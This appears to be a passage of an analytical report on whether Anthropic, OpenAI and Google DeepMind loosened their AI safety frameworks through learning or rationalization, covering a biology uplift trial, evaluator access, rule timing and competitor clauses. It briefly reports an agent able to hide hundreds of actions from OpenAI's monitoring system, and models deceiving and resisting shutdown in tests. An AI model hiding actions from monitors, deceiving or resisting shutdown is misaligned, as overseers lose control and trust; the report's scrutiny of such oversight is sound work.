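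OpenAI's most specific explanation was about the speed of testing. It said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. Evidence that its models were not improving more often would count against this explanation. But OpenAI didn't say how often it had expected to test, or whether the old tests had ever come too late.

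Google DeepMind's post on the third version of its framework earns no marks, because it mentions lessons without naming one.

These low grades are only weak evidence of rationalization, because a company may learn a lot and still write a dull announcement about it. But reading OpenAI's post should barely change an outsider's existing doubts about the company's motives.

### The biology claim and the laboratory trial

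Biology is the only example Anthropic gives of its zone of ambiguity. Anthropic said its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. Passing these tests doesn't establish how dangerous the models are, because answering questions about a virus is different from growing one. To get better evidence, the company supported the laboratory trial whose results it called ambiguous.

Anthropic did not name the trial, and nothing in its announcement confirms which one it was. It was probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their paper is dated 18 February, six days before the announcement, and they describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind. It used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off. They also mention earlier laboratory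 work by Anthropic, but only among studies that were very small or short.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models, and the other could use both. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no laboratory instructions, and had to identify the right materials themselves. They tried to produce a kind of virus that laboratories commonly use as a tool.

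The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models did better on some smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days earlier. They also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

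Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with access modestly reducing a novice's chance of success, having no effect, or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

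"Ambiguous" is a fair word for whether the models helped at all, because the planned comparison could detect only a very large effect. With five successes in the internet group, the other group would have needed about 13, or 17%, for the difference to be statistically significant. That is more than two and a half times the internet group's rate, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of a novice's chances.

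The results are much clearer about large effects. Hong and colleagues say that their upper limit probably rules out more than a 2.62-fold increase, and they conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work. Anthropic's threshold covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, which many of the participants had. If Anthropic had defined significant help as tripling a novice's chances of success, this trial would have been fairly good evidence that those models fell short, but no trial of this size could have shown whether they met a threshold of a 20% improvement.

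Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from Anthropic's threshold, which has no number. More laboratory work could narrow the interval around 1.42, but Anthropic would still have to decide how much help is too much.

Anthropic's other explanation is better supported. It said that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. The trial's participants finished on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared almost six months later. By then Anthropic had published a report on the sabotage risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The language models in the trial also often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, a weakness that better models might well overcome.

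Specialists also disagree about what a laboratory trial can show. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) disputes the idea that would-be attackers are held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by doing. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and warns that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier may give false reassurance. The average result of a trial with undergraduates may also be a poor guide to what one unusually determined person could do.

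If this was Anthropic's trial, the company read it more cautiously than it had to. A company trying to avoid expensive safeguards could have quoted the main result and declared its models safe. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, and according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, it now treats several models as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. However, Anthropic also cited the result's ambiguity as one reason for rewriting the RSP, and an ambiguous result suited that argument better than a reassuring one.

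Naming the trial would have raised the claim's score from two marks to five. Readers would have had an event, figures and an outside source, and could have judged whether "ambiguous" was the right word.

### RAND's Level 5

Anthropic claimed that one company can't meet the highest requirements, and cited RAND's report on protecting model weights as support. The top level of RAND's security scale, Level 5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Anthropic quoted RAND as saying that this level is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

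The report appears to be *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in May 2024, so the word "currently" was about 21 months old when Anthropic quoted it. Even an exact quotation would show only what RAND thought possible in 2024, and Anthropic did not say whether anything had changed since.

A larger problem is that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) doesn't recommend Level 5 security. It recommends security "roughly in line with" Level 4 for novel weapons and for automated research, the most demanding thresholds it lists. RAND's remark therefore can't show that the security Anthropic now leaves to the industry as a whole is out of reach. Anthropic cited the remark only to illustrate how hard the higher levels might be, and it is relevant to ASL-5, which the company had never fully defined. Level 4 may also be impractical for one firm, as Christiano and Karnofsky suggested,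 but Anthropic would need different evidence to show that.

### Access for outsiders

Most claims in the table lack an outside source because the companies hold the records. In 2024 an Anthropic employee wrote on the page *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that no third party could then audit the company's compliance. Someone from METR replied that saying so would be misleading, because the companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders access, on rather different terms.

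Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the company's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. A review that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests may be private.

A reviewer under these rules sees nearly everything in the report, because Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer can publish any criticism, including of the redactions, as long as it doesn't disclose confidential information. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers and their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal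 relationships with anyone there. Reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. Anthropic picks the reviewers, but the trust must approve its choice.

An early review shows that these arrangements can produce open disagreement. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined that argument with the help of non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it, which doesn't mean that the risk was high. METR then published both the original review and an updated one covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. Readers of the public report alone would have had more trouble reaching METR's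 conclusion.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and nearly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

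Biology gets less independent scrutiny. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Its reviewers are the outsiders best placed to judge the zone of ambiguity, but NDTV places SecureBio in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

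OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on the assessment. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that no assessor could read internal Slack messages. If an employee who wasn't on an approved list contacted Apollo's assessors, they had to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

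The publication terms matter most for anyone trying to check a lesson. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A company may never have written down its real reasons for changing a policy, so the rule on conversations applies to some of the evidence an outsider would most want.

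Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and METR's first assessment is narrower than the one it proposed. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares it to contract work, citing a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. An evaluator may still do honest work for a client that has tried to buy it, but a rule on financial interests like Anthropic's needs to cover possible deals as well as existing shares.

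Under these arrangements, no one examines why a company revised its framework. Anthropic's external reviewers assess its account of current risks, and its yearly compliance check covers whether the company followed its procedures. thezvi notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments. But an evaluator with METR's access at Anthropic could, for instance, compare a published retrospective with the complete test results and with what staff wrote about them at the time. The company would have to request that work, or at least agree to it.

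### Security and trade secrets

Companies can object that the missing details are sensitive. Publishing the exact biological questions that a model can answer might help someone make a weapon, and a full description of a company's defences would help a thief. Rivals could also learn from details of training. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies. These risks are real, and some trade secrets are also directly relevant to how dangerous a model is.

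The five marks seldom require such details, though. Anthropic disclosed the late tests, the missing techniques and the 133 million exchanges without giving anyone instructions for causing harm. OpenAI could have said how many of its tests gave unclear results, or which of its rules were hardest to apply, without describing any of the test questions. Hong and colleagues published success rates for work closely related to making a virus.

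When evidence really is secret, an outsider can inspect it and report whether the public summary is fair, but this works only if readers know what the outsider had to leave out. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks examining OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

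METR and Redwood did publish the important finding that an agent could have hidden hundreds of its actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Readers can't tell whether the missing pages contain anything worse. Both organizations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

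A company can also make a later lesson checkable without publishing anything sensitive in advance. Before a laboratory trial, it could give METR or SecureBio a sealed note of the result it expects and the results that would lead it to keep, tighten or drop its threshold. After the trial, the evaluator could publish the note or, if the details are too dangerous to release, confirm that the company's account matches it.

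## Whether the lesson arrived just before the rule would have applied

A loosened rule is more suspicious if it was about to delay something, even if the company describes in detail the lesson it says it learned. Birch kept its promise for as long as doing so required no sacrifice, and its executives objected only when they had a product to release.

Alder might have changed its rule in the same week, though. Engineers may not discover what a security standard requires until they have to meet it, so a company is most likely to notice a rule's faults just before the rule applies. That is also when it gains most from noticing them.

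A change made just before a rule applies is weaker evidence of rationalization if companies study a rule more closely at that point. Anthropic made its change eight days before it activated ASL-3, when the RSP was 611 days old. Suppose a rationalizing company had a 60% chance of acting in those last eight days (this figure and the 30% below are invented). If a learning company was equally likely to act on any of the 611 days, its chance was 1.3%, and the timing alone would cut a reader's confidence in learning from 50% to 2%. But if studying the rule closely gave the learning company a 30% chance of acting in those eight days, confidence would fall only to 33%.

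| What the developer loosened | Date | When the old rule would have applied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's duty to define the next level's tests in advance | 31 March 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 52 days |
| OpenAI's limit on releasing models graded above medium | 15 April 2025 | July 2025 | About three months |
| Anthropic's protection against theft by insiders | 14 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 8 days |
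| Anthropic's pause commitment | 24 February 2026 | Possibly within two years | Unknown |

### Eight days in May 2025

RSP 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. The only change Anthropic listed was to a footnote about employees who might steal a model's weights. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and its successor, version 2.2, both name "internal employees" among the groups that ASL-3 security must guard against. In version 2.1, the company promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

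"Sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defined it by access, not skill. An insider counts as sophisticated if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore doesn't cover even a mediocre programmer who can make that request. It still covers only the employees with the least access to the weights.

In October 2024 Anthropic published plans to remove persistent, high-privilege access to the weights and to grant temporary access only with a justification and an employee's approval. It called the plans non-binding, though it may have carried them out. But under version 2.2, it no longer had to show that its controls would stop people with that access.

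Anthropic explained the change by pointing to the dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's defences on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees who might be able to steal a model would hardly affect the risk. For the lower AI research threshold, it thought the main danger was a model sabotaging the company from inside, which generally doesn't require theft.

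Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, objected the day after the release. He pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion covered, and guessed that it could be a large share. The standard still required protection against criminal groups, which typically break in by hacking an insider. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could withstand criminals using an employee's account if it didn't have to withstand an employee with the same access.

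He also rejected Anthropic's reasons. He argued that someone might steal a model for its commercial value and let it spread, which would make it available to people who wanted weapons, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. He also said ASL-3 had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, including models much more capable than Opus 4.

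The timing made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic had not met the old standard when it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. If so, the policy required the company either to find an equally strong interim measure, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, or to delete the weights.

Greenblatt considered some innocent explanations. Anthropic might have had temporary protections that met the old standard but cost too much to keep, or a late security assessment might have found a weakness. Anthropic might also have changed the rule before deciding that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it would then have made that decision within eight days of the launch. Anthropic could have resolved much of this by saying whether it met the version 2.1 standard on 13 May.

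There is good evidence that staff were studying the standard closely at the time. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing for ASL-3 before it had a model that needed it, because it expected one soon. Karnofsky later wrote that people at Anthropic disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated insiders. A company might well discover such a disagreement only when it began implementing the standard.

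Anthropic also did not try to avoid ASL-3 altogether. It could have declared Opus 4 safely below the threshold, but *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

Karnofsky's account explains the timing better than Anthropic's published reason does. He called the stricter standard unrealistic and thought the company probably met the lower one even without its limits on how fast data could leave its network. Staff could have learned both things by trying to meet the stricter one. Anthropic's published reason was that the stricter protection was unnecessary, which did not depend on anything the company found out in May. Anthropic had also revised the policy six weeks earlier without listing any change on insiders. Both reasons may be true, but the published one doesn't explain why the change came eight days before the launch.

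The same launch prompted a complaint about the duty Anthropic had dropped on 31 March. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of releasing a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet. Anthropic had explained in March that dangerous abilities don't naturally come in discrete levels, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This case is milder than the one about insiders because version 2.1 did define the next thresholds, though it left the safeguards they would require to a future update.

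### OpenAI's three months

OpenAI replaced its "medium or lower" release rule on 15 April 2025. In July, ChatGPT agent became the first product the company treated as High in biology, so the new rule governed its release.

In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in its safety report on a research tool that its models were on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. When it later rewrote the rule, it therefore had good reason to think the rule would soon apply.

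Both a company protecting its products and a company that plans ahead would change a rule before it applied. If OpenAI had waited until July, it would have been rewriting its policy in the middle of a launch, which would look worse. Its next big release, of o3 and o4-mini, came the day after it published the new framework. That release doesn't help decide between the explanations, because OpenAI judged that neither model reached High, so neither needed the new rule.

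OpenAI has not said when it started work on the revision. If work began in early 2024, after the company's first attempts to grade models, the approaching biology threshold probably had little influence on it. If work began in March 2025, the threshold is a much more likely cause. Without a start date, the three-month gap should lower a reader's confidence only a little.

### How close was the next threshold in February 2026?

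Version 3.0 of the RSP looks early if judged only by when the pause commitment would have applied. According to Karnofsky, the higher thresholds might have been up to two years away.

The lower threshold for AI research was much closer. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold.

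Dropping the threshold would have spared Anthropic less work than the dates suggest. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and an affirmative case about the risks from misaligned models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, so it was already doing much of the work. Dropping the threshold mainly meant that this work didn't have to meet a formal standard.

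According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, the company made an early version available to its staff on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect. On the discussion page *joanv's shortform*, joanv asked for clarity on "what looks like a funny coincidence". Someone asked in reply whether Anthropic should have covered Mythos in the Risk Report it published that day, since the new policy extends to internal models that pose significant additional risks, but allowed that those risks may not have been clear yet.

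Anthropic can't have written version 3.0 in response to Mythos's first day of use, because the drafting took far longer than a day. But it could have chosen the publication date with Mythos in mind, and people at the company presumably knew something about the model's abilities before they gave it to colleagues. The matching dates justify asking Anthropic when it first tested Mythos against the old thresholds, but they don't show that the model had crossed one.

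### Karnofsky's case for changing the rule early

Karnofsky has answered the charge of convenient timing more fully than anybody else. Set out in steps, his argument is this:

1. Under the old RSP, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, which could have done the company extreme damage.
2. The pause would have had little discernible public benefit, because Anthropic could not yet have convinced others of the danger.
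3. People at Anthropic therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities, or that its safeguards were on track.
4. The old rule was distorting the company's planning and risk assessment every day, before any model had crossed those thresholds.
5. Dropping the rule at the last possible moment would have been a worse signal to other companies than a principled revision made earlier.
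6. Anthropic was therefore right to change the rule before it applied, and should have done so sooner.

He says he first pressed for the change in February 2025, which makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the argument to rescue a product in 2026. Outsiders have only his word for the date, but he made the claim where many colleagues could see it, and company records could prove him wrong.

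The early date of Karnofsky's proposal helps show that he wasn't reacting to a launch, but it also limits how much of his case can rest on what happened under ASL-3. He had begun advising Anthropic heavily on the RSP about a year after the company adopted it, and had joined full-time only in January 2025. When he started pressing for the change, Anthropic had not yet activated ASL-3 or spent the nine months after that failing to establish whether the risk was high. Those experiences may have strengthened his view or persuaded his colleagues, but they can't have caused his first proposal.

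While Karnofsky was arguing for a new policy, Anthropic kept publishing the old one. In March and May 2025, it described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". That is hard to reconcile with his view that the higher safeguards couldn't be reached within two years without something like a pause. One employee's opinion isn't the company's position, and Anthropic didn't say how soon the safeguards could be achieved. But people relying on the policy couldn't have known that an employee whose main job was the RSP wanted to replace it.

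The claim that an early revision sends a better signal is partly convincing. If a company gives up a promise a year before it matters, legislators and customers have time to respond. But the company also avoids breaking the promise when doing so would look worst, so it would have a selfish reason to revise early. "Early" is also relative, since Karnofsky himself thought the last possible moment could come fairly soon.

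He considered drafting the new policy and holding it back until Anthropic needed to use its competitor clause, and he concedes that this would not obviously have been wrong. One of his reasons against it was the practical problem that staff would have had two incompatible plans, one aimed at what they could achieve and the other at whatever would make the risk very low.

The argument depends on the second step. If the only problem were that people under pressure make biased judgements, Anthropic could have kept the rule and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. It would have needed to remove the rule only if pausing would do little good, and it could not have tested that by running the RSP.

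### An admission that also helps the speaker

American courts usually exclude second-hand statements. They allow some statements by people who can't testify, when the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it was true. By the same reasoning, a damaging admission has a high likelihood ratio.

Karnofsky's remark about pressure hurts Anthropic because it describes the conditions under which the company was judging whether its own models were dangerous. It gives readers a reason to doubt decisions such as the one on Opus 4.6 two weeks earlier. Even readers who accept his assurance that those decisions were reasonable will want someone else to check them.

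But the remark is also the third step of his argument. Someone who wanted to drop the rule for other reasons would benefit from saying that it was corrupting people's judgement. In the earlier invented example, a damaging admission was six times as likely from a learning company as from a rationalizing one. The ratio should be lower when the admission also supports the speaker's case. If the probabilities were 60% and 30%, the ratio would be 2, and a reader who started undecided would end up 67% confident that the company had learned, instead of 86%.

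Karnofsky makes a concession elsewhere in his post that is better evidence of candour, because it weakens the case for the policy he was defending. He writes that Anthropic should ideally have required outside review of its Risk Reports at a somewhat lower level of capability, and that it set the threshold where it did partly because it ran short of time. This makes his account of his own reasons more believable, but it can't establish what persuaded the people who approved the change.

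### Other events on the same dates

Critics can nearly always find a rival's launch near a revision. Suppose three rivals each release something important every six weeks, on unrelated dates. There is about a 70% chance that at least one release falls within a week before or after any given day. A reader who finds a release that close to a revision has therefore learned almost nothing about why the company changed its rules.

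When Anthropic released Opus 4, customers could already use OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Greenblatt thought these models were about as likely as Opus 4 to need ASL-3 protections but had much weaker ones. If Anthropic had delayed Opus 4 to fix its insider controls, it would have lost time to these less protected rivals. That gave it a motive to change the rule, and perhaps a defensible reason, but it did not mention competition when it explained version 2.2.

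The company's own launches are more informative because its rules govern them directly. Opus 4 is the clearest example. If Anthropic had narrowed the insider rule in January 2025, or in July after meeting the old standard at launch, the change would have looked much less suspicious.

In February 2026 Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the US defence department, which wanted the company to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute reached its height in the week that version 3.0 appeared. Weakening the RSP did not meet the department's demands, because the disputed limits were terms of use, not part of the RSP. Anthropic refused those demands the same week. The dispute could have affected when the company published version 3.0, but it doesn't explain why Karnofsky began arguing for a new policy, since he did so about a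 year before the dispute.

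## Why three developers arrived at similar revisions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete for the same customers and staff, yet their revised frameworks have a good deal in common. This similarity is a reason to trust each company's explanation for its changes only if the revisions really are alike and each company reached them on its own. In that case, the faults that all three found in their earlier rules were probably real.

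### The competitor clauses

In September 2023 Anthropic left itself almost no room to excuse risks from its own models by pointing to a rival's. It could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and it would have consulted governments first. In a footnote on measuring risk, it excluded other companies' language models from the existing danger, writing that if those models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

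As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic broadened the exception in its second version. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, only to "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger, so it might lower its safeguards. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

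OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capability "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

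The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) includes other companies' models among several factors in deciding whether a release is safe enough. The company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if "other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations". The passage sets no minimum level of protection and doesn't require the company to announce that it relied on the comparison.

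OpenAI has a similar provision outside its formal clause. When its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the safeguards for any release, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The three conditions don't apply to that review, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence an OpenAI decision without any public acknowledgement.

The clauses would still work differently in a crisis. Suppose a fourth developer is about to finish a dangerous model with almost no safeguards. Under its second version, Anthropic could have lowered its own safeguards based on that forecast. OpenAI would have had to wait and confirm the facts, and it would also have had to keep its safeguards stronger than the fourth developer's, which Anthropic's version did not require.

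Anthropic has since reversed its clause. Under version 3.0, it starts from a lower set of safeguards and promises stronger ones if its rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation.

### Standards, reports and final decisions

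The table compares the three frameworks as they stood in 2025.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals with weak safeguards | May lower its own | May lower its own on three conditions | One factor in judging a release |
| Standard for safeguards | Withstand persistent attempts at misuse | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Bring risk to an "appropriate level" |
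| Written argument | Capability and Safeguards Reports | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Safety case |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Review before release |
| Persuasion | Left out | Removed | Added |

All three companies focus more on what safeguards should achieve than on which safeguards to install. Anthropic called its new requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". OpenAI gives pages of examples but warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. For security, Google DeepMind follows the goals in RAND's scale but not the concrete measures RAND lists with them.

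In 2025 OpenAI called its practice of regrading models after adding safeguards "flawed" and began to assess each safeguard separately. The old method could presumably show that a safeguarded model failed a test, but not how well the safeguards would resist a determined attacker. Neither of the other companies had graded models this way, so this change looks more like OpenAI's own discovery than most of the others do.

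The written arguments come partly from the same source, the safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power used safety cases long before AI companies did. Google DeepMind requires one for models that reach its thresholds. Anthropic said that safety case methods had inspired its new procedures, which include the two reports.

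The chief executive is central to the final decision at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided together and informed the board before a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI notes that the group can't "filibuster" a decision by withholding them. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had no section on governance, but version 3.1 has one.

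### Four explanations

The companies may have discovered the same facts separately, copied one another, responded to the same commercial pressure, or followed the same advisers and laws. Each explanation would lead a reader to expect different evidence.

| Explanation | Order of changes | Wording | Where the companies differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same evidence, found separately | Each changes after its own tests | Different terms, with each company's own results | Where their results differ |
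| Imitation | One leads and others follow | Shared phrases and citations | Where a copied rule doesn't suit the follower |
| Same commercial pressure | Each changes when a rule becomes costly | No particular pattern | On cheap rules more than costly ones |
| Shared advisers and law | Changes follow new guidance or laws | Terms from the guidance or law | Where the guidance or law is silent |

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) argues that organisations in the same field can become alike without getting better at their work. It attributes this to three pressures, which it distinguishes from market competition. Under mimetic pressure, an organisation that is unsure what to do copies one that seems successful. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from others the organisation depends on. Normative pressure comes from professionals who have similar training, belong to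 the same networks and carry ideas from one employer to the next.

"The Iron Cage Revisited" predicts that organisations will copy others more when they don't understand well how their own methods produce results. This closely describes AI safety testing, since the companies themselves say the science is immature. Copying under those conditions can be sensible, but it doesn't show that the organisation being copied got it right.

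### Order and wording

OpenAI acknowledges some borrowing. In a footnote, it writes that its two kinds of report parallel those in Anthropic's updated RSP, and it links to version 2.1, which Anthropic had put into effect only two weeks earlier. In another footnote, OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

The two companies' wording matches most closely in a passage that has no footnote. Both promise to investigate "reported or otherwise identified potential instances of noncompliance with this policy" and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if a report proves true. Anthropic's changelog lists no change to this passage after October 2024, so its version seems to be about six months older. The companies are very unlikely to have written these sentences independently, though they might have used a common template.

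The copied complaints procedure shows that OpenAI's staff had Anthropic's policy, or something very close to it, in front of them when they wrote their own. This doesn't discredit either company, but where the two frameworks agree on something more important, a reader can't assume that OpenAI would have thought of it independently.

Anthropic didn't make every change first. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, shows that Google DeepMind's second version covered deceptive alignment in February 2025. A deceptively aligned model only appears to share its developers' aims. In April 2025, OpenAI added research categories for models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards. Anthropic didn't make sabotage a separate category until February 2026.

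Shared evidence may explain the similar revisions better than imitation does. In September 2025, Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that some recent models had plotted and deceived in test scenarios. The revisions also mostly added work, so commercial pressure explains them poorly. But companies that read the same published experiments did not discover the problem independently, even if they all learned from it.

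The competitor clauses are much harder to attribute to evidence. When OpenAI wrote its clause, it said that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe biological or cyber risks. It therefore had no experience of running the safeguards that the clause would let it lower. Ten months later, Anthropic conceded that the competitive situation it feared had not arisen. Both companies were acting on a forecast, which supported a rule that could save them money.

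Imitation and commercial pressure could each explain the similar clauses, and no public evidence settles the choice between them. The exception METR proposed in 2023 is a third possible source. OpenAI promised to publicly acknowledge any use of its clause, a promise that resembles METR's terms. OpenAI also cited "a growing number of labs producing frontier AI models" as a reason for updating its framework, which points towards competition.

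### Advisers and laws in common

All three companies name METR as an influence. Anthropic thanked it for "substantial advice and collaboration" on the first RSP. Google DeepMind cites METR's work on safety policies in the same footnote as Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. In its legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI credits METR with the original proposal.

They also all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. Anthropic says conversations there helped it choose which dangers to prioritize, OpenAI takes feedback from the forum, and Google DeepMind cites the forum's technical reports. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the three companies joined others in promising to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. That promise explains why companies have such documents, but it left them to choose most of the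 details.

Most of the 2025 revisions came too early for laws to have required them. The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, after OpenAI's revision and before Google DeepMind's third version. California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, a week after that third version appeared. Drafts of both were public, so the companies could have anticipated them, but no legal deadline required OpenAI to revise its framework in April.

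Companies have influenced the laws in turn. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and that such frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A rule that a company later adopts because the law requires it may have started in a rival's policy. In that case, the law looks like independent support for an idea that lawmakers took from the industry.

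### Persuasion as a test case

Persuasion helps separate the explanations because the companies treated it so differently. OpenAI had graded its models' power to persuade since 2023 but dropped the category in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. Anthropic had never set such a threshold, and wrote in May 2025 that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but that it didn't yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it.

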